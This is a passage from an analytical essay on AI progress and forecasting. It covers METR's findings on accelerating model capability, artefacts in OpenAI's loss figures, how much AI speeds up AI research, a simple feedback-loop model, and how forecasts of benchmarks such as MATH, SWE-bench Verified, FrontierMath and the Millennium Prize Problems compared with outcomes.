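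Anthropic introduced a larger class of models with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at that point and found that the data fit quite well if the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. A jump without a change of slope doesn't fit, as METR had already argued, but some of the acceleration METR measured may be a one-time gain from model size.

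METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This doesn't completely rule out an effect of size, because training compute could have grown at its usual long-run rate while one release received an unusually large share of it and the smaller models around it received less. dprkay considers a version of this explanation because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7.

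Size explains less about the models that followed. In September, Opus 5.5, from the smaller Opus class, had a lower loss and a higher score than Fable 5.1. dprkay finds that Opus models have recently gained 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos class. These trends would soon cross, so the Opus models may be catching up, perhaps because Anthropic trains them on outputs from the larger models.

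OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to separate the effect of size from that of better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the points followed the old scaling curve, OpenAI's progress would have come from using more compute. If they fell below it, OpenAI must have improved its methods or data.

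### Artefacts in the loss figures

The same total loss gives a different loss per token if a tokenizer divides the text into a different number of tokens. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another for GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer divided the test code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.877 on GPT-4's scale, and the true improvement would be 0.033 instead of 0.006. The early part of the curve would then be less flat than it looks, and the break would be less sharp.

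A tokenizer change is unlikely to explain the whole fall in 2026. A new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 18% more tokens to lower the loss from about 0.90 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 without any improvement in the model. Developers usually change tokenizers to reduce the number of tokens.

The small test set is a more serious problem for generalising than for detecting a trend. Because every model predicts the same code, unusually difficult passages affect all of them, and much of the random error cancels out when comparing models. But a developer that trains on more code may lower its loss on this test without improving equally on other text. Raschka mentions the share of code in training data among the details that developers still adjust. If a larger share of code caused the break, the break should be much smaller for losses on ordinary prose.

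Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI already used held-out internal code to evaluate GPT-4.5, so the company probably didn't choose internal code just to produce an impressive chart. Public text is less suitable because copies of it often end up in training data.

Kaplan points out that developers can also raise a model's loss without making the finished model worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by adding other training objectives. A base model measured before that final stage would look worse than one measured after it. Such differences could distort individual data points, but they would have to affect several models in the same direction to create the whole break.

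### Why the general indices didn't show OpenAI's break

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index shows a trend break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, METR researchers propose that models improve in two partly separate ways: through better base models, which lower loss, and through better use of additional output tokens, which doesn't lower it. Both indices allow long answers, so they include both kinds of improvement.

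OpenAI's progress could therefore have shifted from better reasoning to lower loss without changing the total rate. Until late 2025, its models improved mainly through reasoning while their loss stayed flat. In 2026, their loss fell quickly. If gains from reasoning slowed at the same time, the indices could have continued on the same trend.

However, simply adding the two gains doesn't fit the published scores. If each unit of loss reduction added as many points as it did from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points. The actual gain was 27, including any improvement from RL. Either the comparison with GPT-4.5 exaggerates the effect of lower loss, or lower loss adds less once a model can reason.

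The second possibility seems plausible because a reasoning model can already work out step by step some of what a better base model does immediately. It also fits OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more tasks without written reasoning. Researchers could test METR's hypothesis by comparing the same models' scores with reasoning turned off or with a fixed limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, these scores should show a break in early 2026.

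Noise could hide a small break in the indices but not a large one. If the trend had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year in February 2026, models would have been about 10 points above the old line by November. Comparisons between two models have an error of about 4.5 points, so a gap that large would be hard to miss. A one-third increase in the rate would have added only 3.5 points and might have gone unnoticed. dprkay also suspects that capability indices tend to produce straight lines because researchers design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

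### How much research AI can do

AI research assistance is unlikely to be the main cause of either break, given the dates. dprkay guesses that algorithmic improvements take three to six months to show up in pretraining. Spud appeared around March 2026, which would mean that much of the research behind it dates from 2025 or earlier, when AI agents were weaker. At Anthropic, METR's faster period begins in October 2025, a month before Opus 4.5 came out. AI could still be causing most of the speedup now, which is what METR's 80% estimate refers to.

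According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI at Anthropic couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

A company can still speed up its research a lot if AI handles routine work. Suppose writing code and running experiments take up 60% of researchers' time and AI makes this part ten times as fast. Work that took 100 hours then takes 46, so research goes 2.2 times as fast even though people still come up with all the ideas. But research can never go more than 2.5 times as fast unless AI also helps with the other 40%. If Anthropic's acceleration comes from this kind of help, it may soon level off.

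Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa argues from this that coding agents alone have made the company's individual researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. The result depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else held constant, eight times the code would double the output. But if every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, extra code alone adds nothing.

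The amount of code written is also an unreliable measure of useful work. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests.

Cost may limit this kind of speedup too. By mid-August, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use were using $7,500 worth of tokens a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier, according to dprkay. Even if OpenAI's own cost is a tenth of that, dprkay expects only a few more doublings before this level of use becomes unaffordable.

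### A feedback loop and extrapolation

Forecasts based on past inputs assume that better models don't change how quickly developers find better methods. That assumption fails if AI does a growing share of the research. A sixfold yearly efficiency gain measured while people did nearly all the research would be a poor guide to a year in which AI agents did half of it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, this labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. METR's findings made him much more confident in the first stage and slightly more confident in the other two.

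The second stage is uncertain because researchers also need compute for experiments. Anthropic roughly doubled its rate of progress without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps without more chips. But compute could still limit research to several times today's speed. Davidson adds that some efficiency gains may appear only when training runs get larger. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

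A simple model shows why past trends could give little warning of such a loop. Let $S$ be the number of points gained from today, $v$ the current rate of progress, and $d$ the number of points over which the rate doubles. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = v \cdot 2^{S/d}, \qquad S(t) = -d\,\log_2\!\left(1 - \frac{v\ln 2}{d}\,t\right)$$

METR's estimates imply that the rate at Anthropic almost doubled while scores rose by roughly 30 points, so this calculation uses $d = 30$ and $v = 29$ points a year. This is an extreme case because it assumes that feedback caused the whole acceleration.

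After six months, the formula predicts a gain of about 18 points, compared with 14.5 for a straight line. That difference is about the size of the error in a single AI model's ECI score. After a year, the predictions are 48 and 29 points. By eighteen months, the formula has reached infinity, so something would have to slow progress before then. A forecaster who waits for clear evidence of acceleration may get only a few months' warning.

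Feedback can also leave progress on a straight line, if each new improvement is harder to find than the last and the difficulty grows as fast as the research effort. The current rate would then depend on AI continuing to improve as a researcher, even though the chart would look normal.

Deliberate pauses could make the next year's data harder to interpret. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If Anthropic's progress slows in 2027, forecasters will have to work out whether the cause was this delay, the end of a one-time gain from RL, or a limit on how much AI can speed up research.

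## How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters badly underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022, came fairly close on most benchmarks in 2025, and missed nearly all the mathematical results of 2026. Many forecasts have also been too high, though these get less attention.

### The jump on MATH in 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest with prize money for professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The actual score was 50.3%, which they had not expected until about 2025.

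Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the record score came out on the day the question closed, from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. The best score before that was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been somewhat too high if the deadline had been one day earlier.

The forecasters probably weren't careless. Hypermind, the platform they used, limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt had also paid for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. That forecast put a score of 50.3% at about the 75th percentile for 2026. AI researchers might have done worse. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. As a reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out, though, there was a precedent in LAMBADA,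 a language test on which scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it.

The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU and, to a lesser extent, on a video benchmark. They slightly overestimated progress on the fourth benchmark, which tests image classifiers on pictures deliberately altered to mislead them.

Steinhardt's own forecast the next year was more accurate, and he had published his reasoning in advance. For the MATH benchmark, he listed possible improvements and found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 points. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) puts the actual gain at about 18 points, achieved by a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics. He had identified most of the causes but forgot that larger models are usually also trained on more text.

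The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a larger test, with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects). The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% on MATH in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they guessed so low because they had missed the Minerva result. One participant skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

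| Forecast | Basis | Target date | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August–September 2021 | Judgement of paid forecasters | June 2022 | 12.7% on MATH | 50.3% | Far too low |
| Hypermind, August–September 2021 | Judgement of paid forecasters | June 2022 | 57.1% on MMLU | About 68% | Too low |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | Trends and likely improvements | June 2023 | MATH result at his 41st percentile | 69.6% | Slightly too high |
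| Steinhardt, July 2022 | Trends and likely improvements | June 2023 | MMLU result at his 66th percentile | 86.4% | Slightly too low |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | Judgement of paid forecasters | June 2023 | 72.5% on MMLU | 86.4% | Too low |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Judgement and debate | July 2025 | 2.3% chance of mathematics olympiad gold | Happened | Far too low |
| XPT experts, 2022 | Judgement and debate | July 2025 | 8.6% chance of mathematics olympiad gold | Happened | Far too low |

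Across the olympiad question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports these figures and scores all 38 questions that had resolved by then. Over the whole set, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend. But many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so this result is weak evidence of how well the program would have done on AI alone.

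### Coding scores and the supposed stall

In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used scaling trends to project how often AI-written programs would pass their tests. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had lifted the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. On the same curve, the pass rate would reach only about 80% with a budget of $1 billion and 90% with a budget of $1 trillion.

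Record pass rates were already above these projections when CSET published them, because people had found better ways to use existing models. The curve may have been right about how much a larger budget alone would raise pass rates, but it was too low from the start as a forecast of the best coding scores, as CSET itself concluded.

CSET also saw early signs that growth in training compute was slowing. This observation held for about two years, since nearly every frontier model before Grok 3 used no more compute than GPT-4. Dean and Lifland (2025) recall in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that by the end of 2024, people were widely debating whether scaling had "hit a wall".

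The idea that progress had stalled was roughly correct for OpenAI's pretraining and stayed so for another year, because the loss of OpenAI's models hardly fell until early 2026. But it was wrong about capability when people made the claim, because the ECI record had been rising more than twice as fast since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that the lull in spending was weak evidence of diminishing returns, because developers mostly hadn't tried a tenfold increase. A developer that waits gets more from the same compute, because methods keep improving. Scaling up also requires securing a cluster that costs perhaps ten times as much as the training run. There had been a similar lull after GPT-3.

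From this, Epoch AI predicted that the next generation of models would bring a jump at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If methods double in efficiency every five months, ten times the compute equals about 17 months of algorithmic progress. Adding the ten months of ordinary progress that remained before the end of 2025 gave 27 months, more than had passed since GPT-4's release.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was an early and disappointing test. Epoch AI had expected the next base models from OpenAI and Anthropic to improve about as much as Grok 3 had over Grok 2, though it considered this forecast slightly optimistic. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o's loss by only about a third as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5's. On Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's ECI, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o less than half as much as o3 did, although o3 had almost the same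 pretraining loss as GPT-4o.

A large jump did arrive in 2025, but mostly for a different reason. Epoch AI deserves some credit for also expecting much more RL for reasoning, but it based its calculation on larger pretraining runs. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5 by early 2026. It also repeats the common guess that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base model. Some people had expected GPT-4.5 to bring OpenAI's rapid fall in loss, which came about a year later than they had hoped.

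### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Several groups made forecasts for the same benchmarks at nearly the same time, which allows a direct comparison of their methods.

The evaluation company Apollo Research tested six forecasting methods. Each started from either training compute or release date, and predicted the benchmark score either directly or through one of two measures of general ability. The first measure was the main statistical factor behind a set of benchmark scores. The second was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by having users compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

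After trying all six methods on 38 older models, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used release date and Elo, partly because those figures are public for most frontier models:

$$\text{Elo} = a + bt, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma\big(c\,(\text{Elo} - d)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the release date and $\sigma$ is the usual S-shaped curve. The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how the ratings of the best models rise over time, and $c$ and $d$ are specific to each benchmark. Using two steps helps because many models have an Elo rating but few have been tested on an expensive agent benchmark, so only the second step depends on scarce data.

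Apollo made two versions of its forecast. The low-effort version assumes a model running in a simple agent program, like the one Apollo used to test 17 models on software problems. The high-effort version is based on the best publicly reported scores, from developers who had tuned the tools and prompts.

The other main source is a survey by AI Digest that 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. The table also includes Epoch AI's forecast and predictions from a handful of users of the forecasting site Metaculus, taken from its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld has simple computer tasks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. FrontierMath here means the main problem set, without the harder Tier 4.

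| Forecast | Basis | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench | OSWorld | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | Median judgement | 88% | 62% | 1.1 | 60% | 40% |
| Metaculus | Judgement of 8 to 12 people | 89.3% | 70.3% | | 70.8% | |
| Apollo Research, low effort, February 2025 | Release date and Elo | 54% | 55% | 0.73 | | |
| Apollo Research, high effort, February 2025 | Release date and Elo | 87% | 66% | | | |
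| Epoch AI, early 2025 | Compute and algorithmic progress | 90% | | | | 75% |
| Actual, end of 2025 | | 80.9% | 82% | 1.13 | 72.6% | 40.7% |

The actual scores and most of the explanations come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They are the best results anyone reported, so they are a fair test of Apollo's high-effort forecasts but not of its low-effort ones. On RE-Bench, Apollo had only a low-effort forecast. It expected models to match the human expert around December 2026, and they did so at least a year earlier. That was still inside Apollo's 95% interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. (The score of 1.13 also covers only five of the seven problems.)

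The errors depended more on the benchmark than on the forecasting method. Excluding the low-effort version, all four forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, by 6 to 9 points, and all three for Cybench were too low, by 12 to 20 points, so averaging the methods would have helped very little. The forecasts weren't fully independent, since Metaculus took its questions from the survey and all the forecasters started from much the same published scores.

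Some survey respondents had underestimated Cybench scores because they thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. They expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified, reasoning that developers were optimising for the benchmark and that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI still finds both arguments sound and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Apollo had warned that its forecasts might be too low because most models in its data couldn't reason at length. Its forecasts were too low for Cybench and probably for RE-Bench, but too high for SWE-bench Verified.

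The survey's near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement, the median was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. One Epoch AI researcher predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and later attributed the error partly to reading too much into o3.

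Survey respondents judged their own uncertainty well on the five benchmarks. They could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and about 81% of those ranges did. They did worse on other questions. Only 58% of the ranges for AI companies' revenue contained the answer, and the median forecast of $16 billion was about half the true figure. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical and biological risk from medium to high, which it did.

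The best-known forecast that was too high is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in April 2025. It predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. The group later estimated that, overall, progress on the measures it could check was about 65% as fast as predicted. For coding time horizons, the result depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace implied by its actual model.

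### Index and time-horizon forecasts in 2026

The ECI trend line forecast GPT-6 Astra's score to within a point. The line through earlier record-setting reasoning models, extended to 3 September 2026, reached about 165.3. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166. Epoch AI has revised its estimates for older models by about as much as the difference. However, this check extends only three months past the last model in the fit and doesn't test whether the line would have predicted a break in the trend.

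Forecasts of time horizons have been less accurate, and mostly too low. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 50% horizon of 24 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon was about a working week, close to the 80th percentile of her forecast.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about METR's 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecasts then looked far too low, but the record rises in steps, so they could still end up close. In October, the longest 80% horizon in METR's data was still 3.1 hours.

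### FrontierMath Tier 4

When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, expected much less. In *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, they bet on the best result by the end of 2026. After GPT-5.4 came out in March, when models had solved 20 of the 48 problems, the 33 traders' prices implied a median of about 68% and a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more. One trader commented that they had probably overreacted to GPT-5.4.

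A forecaster could have got close by fitting an S-shaped curve to two data points. Such a curve becomes a straight line when the score $s$ is replaced by $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. On that scale, the best result rose from −2.9 (a score of 5%) in July 2025 to −0.3 (42%) in March 2026, or about 0.33 a month. At that rate, it would have reached 84% in early September and 95% by the end of the year.

That calculation was made in hindsight, and the same method would have failed on the main set of FrontierMath problems a year earlier. After o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% within weeks, extending the curve would have given nearly perfect scores by the spring of 2025, but the actual score at the end of the year was 40.7%. The rise on Tier 4 was spread over eight months and several models, which seems a sensible reason to trust that trend more, though two examples can't establish a rule.

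GPT-6 Astra also shows that a model with an ordinary index score can have a startling result on one benchmark. Lee gives it 170 on a mathematics-only version of the ECI, four points above its general score. That gap equals roughly 3 months of progress at the general score's usual rate. The model scored 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1.

### Proofs of famous problems

OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the check the next day. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems,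 each of which has a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

Forecasters had considered such results, but expected them much later. According to *Wave 2* (2025), the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts about the Millennium problems in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their median answer. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was stricter, requiring that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Also on Metaculus, isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020) lists forecasts for solutions by humans or machines. On Manifold, people bet on *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028* and *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X*.

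| Forecast | Outcome in question | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 | 60% | September 2026 | Too low |
| Metaculus, 17 people | AI solves one independently, with journal publication | Median of December 2035 | First proofs in 2026 | Probably years too late |
| Metaculus, 61 people | Anyone solves the next Millennium problem | Median of September 2031 | September 2026 | 5 years too late |
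| Metaculus | Anyone proves or disproves the Riemann hypothesis | Median of December 2059 | November 2026 | 33 years too late |
| Manifold | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | 14% | November 2026 | Too low |
| Manifold | AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | 18% | November 2026 | Too low |

Individually, these forecasts are weak because few people took part, most had little to gain from being right, and some may not have updated their answers for months. But they all erred in the same direction, and so did Epoch AI, which in early 2025 expected models to assist mathematicians by the end of that year but not to do original research.

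Traders also gave a 3% chance to Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027*. They were right that OpenAI wouldn't be first, but only because Anthropic found a proof first. A low probability on one company's success can turn out to be accurate even when it is a poor forecast of what the technology can do.

Progress on an open problem is hard to forecast partly because there are no partial scores. Models had solved none of the Millennium problems in 2025, so forecasters had no trend to extend. Tier 4 may have been the best available proxy, because its problems were research-level and its scores were rising quickly. But even a forecaster who knew that a model would solve nearly all of Tier 4 couldn't have inferred that models were close to solving the Riemann hypothesis.

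### Errors by target, horizon and method

Forecast errors in benchmark points, loss and probabilities can't be compared directly, but many can be converted into time. Marin's forecast of a model's loss was off by the amount that 10% more compute would change it. When compute grows fivefold a year, a 10% increase takes about three weeks. For Apollo's high-effort forecasts, the conversion uses its predicted scores for January 2026 and the dates on which it expected models to reach 90%.

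| Target | Forecast | How far the prediction reached | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Marin, model with 25 billion parameters | 300 times the compute | About 3 weeks |
| Index | ECI line, GPT-6 Astra | 3 months | Under a month |
| Single benchmark | Apollo Research, SWE-bench Verified | 11 months | Progress about 3 months slower |
| Single benchmark | Apollo Research, Cybench | 11 months | Progress about 6 months faster |
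| Single benchmark | Hypermind, MATH | 9 months | Progress about 3 years faster |
| Named ability | Metaculus, Riemann hypothesis | Decades | Progress 33 years faster |

This ranking is what one would expect, because loss and indices average over many small skills, so a surprise in one has little effect. A benchmark covers fewer skills, and a proof needs a particular combination of skills at once.

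The table exaggerates the contrast, though. Marin knew its own recipe and compute, and had made the smaller models specifically for the forecast, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4. The index forecast covered only three months. Over two or three years, an index forecast could easily be worse than a one-year benchmark forecast. Extending the older ECI trend of 6 points a year from September 2024 would have given a forecast that is now 22 points too low.

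The size of forecast errors depended less on how far ahead the forecasts looked than on whether a new kind of method arrived before the deadline. The miss on MATH came within a year, while Steinhardt's forecasts over a similar period in 2022 and 2023 were good. Minerva in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024 both produced gains that nobody could have predicted from earlier scores. In 2025, developers mostly extended existing reasoning models, and forecasts a year ahead were reasonably accurate. The olympiad result of July 2025 surprised people who had made forecasts in 2022, but would have been much less surprising to anyone who had seen o3.

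Low starting scores also make forecasting harder. Models began at 7% on MATH, 2% on FrontierMath, 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and zero on the Millennium problems, and forecasters had trouble with all four. A score near zero barely shows how much a model must improve before its score starts rising quickly.

No method was clearly best. CSET's compute curve and Epoch AI's compute argument both missed changes in how developers trained and used models. Apollo's trend method did about as well as the survey and was much easier to reproduce. Judgement's one advantage is that people can respond at once to news such as o3, although they overreacted slightly in that case.

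### Which forecasts people remember

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress, although a list of famous misses can give that impression. In the second year of Steinhardt's forecasts, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had expected slightly more progress than occurred. *The AI Risk Spectrum* nevertheless uses this result as part of its evidence that experts have been surprised for over a decade and that forecasts consistently underestimate near-term progress.

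The choice of questions adds to this impression. Researchers build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, so scores start low and can exceed forecasts by much more than they can fall short. Overly optimistic or pessimistic predictions without dates, such as most claims that AI progress will hit a wall, can't be scored and are usually left out of the record.

Complete sets of forecasts are better evidence. In the 2025 survey of five benchmarks, the median forecast was clearly too low on two, too high on one and almost exact on two. The respondents weren't typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. A survey of less enthusiastic people might have produced lower forecasts and larger errors.

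The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions each year and grades all of them. Of its 16 research predictions, it counts nine as correct, two as partly correct and five as wrong, and it finds that the misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked that prediction wrong a year later, though spending has since passed that amount.
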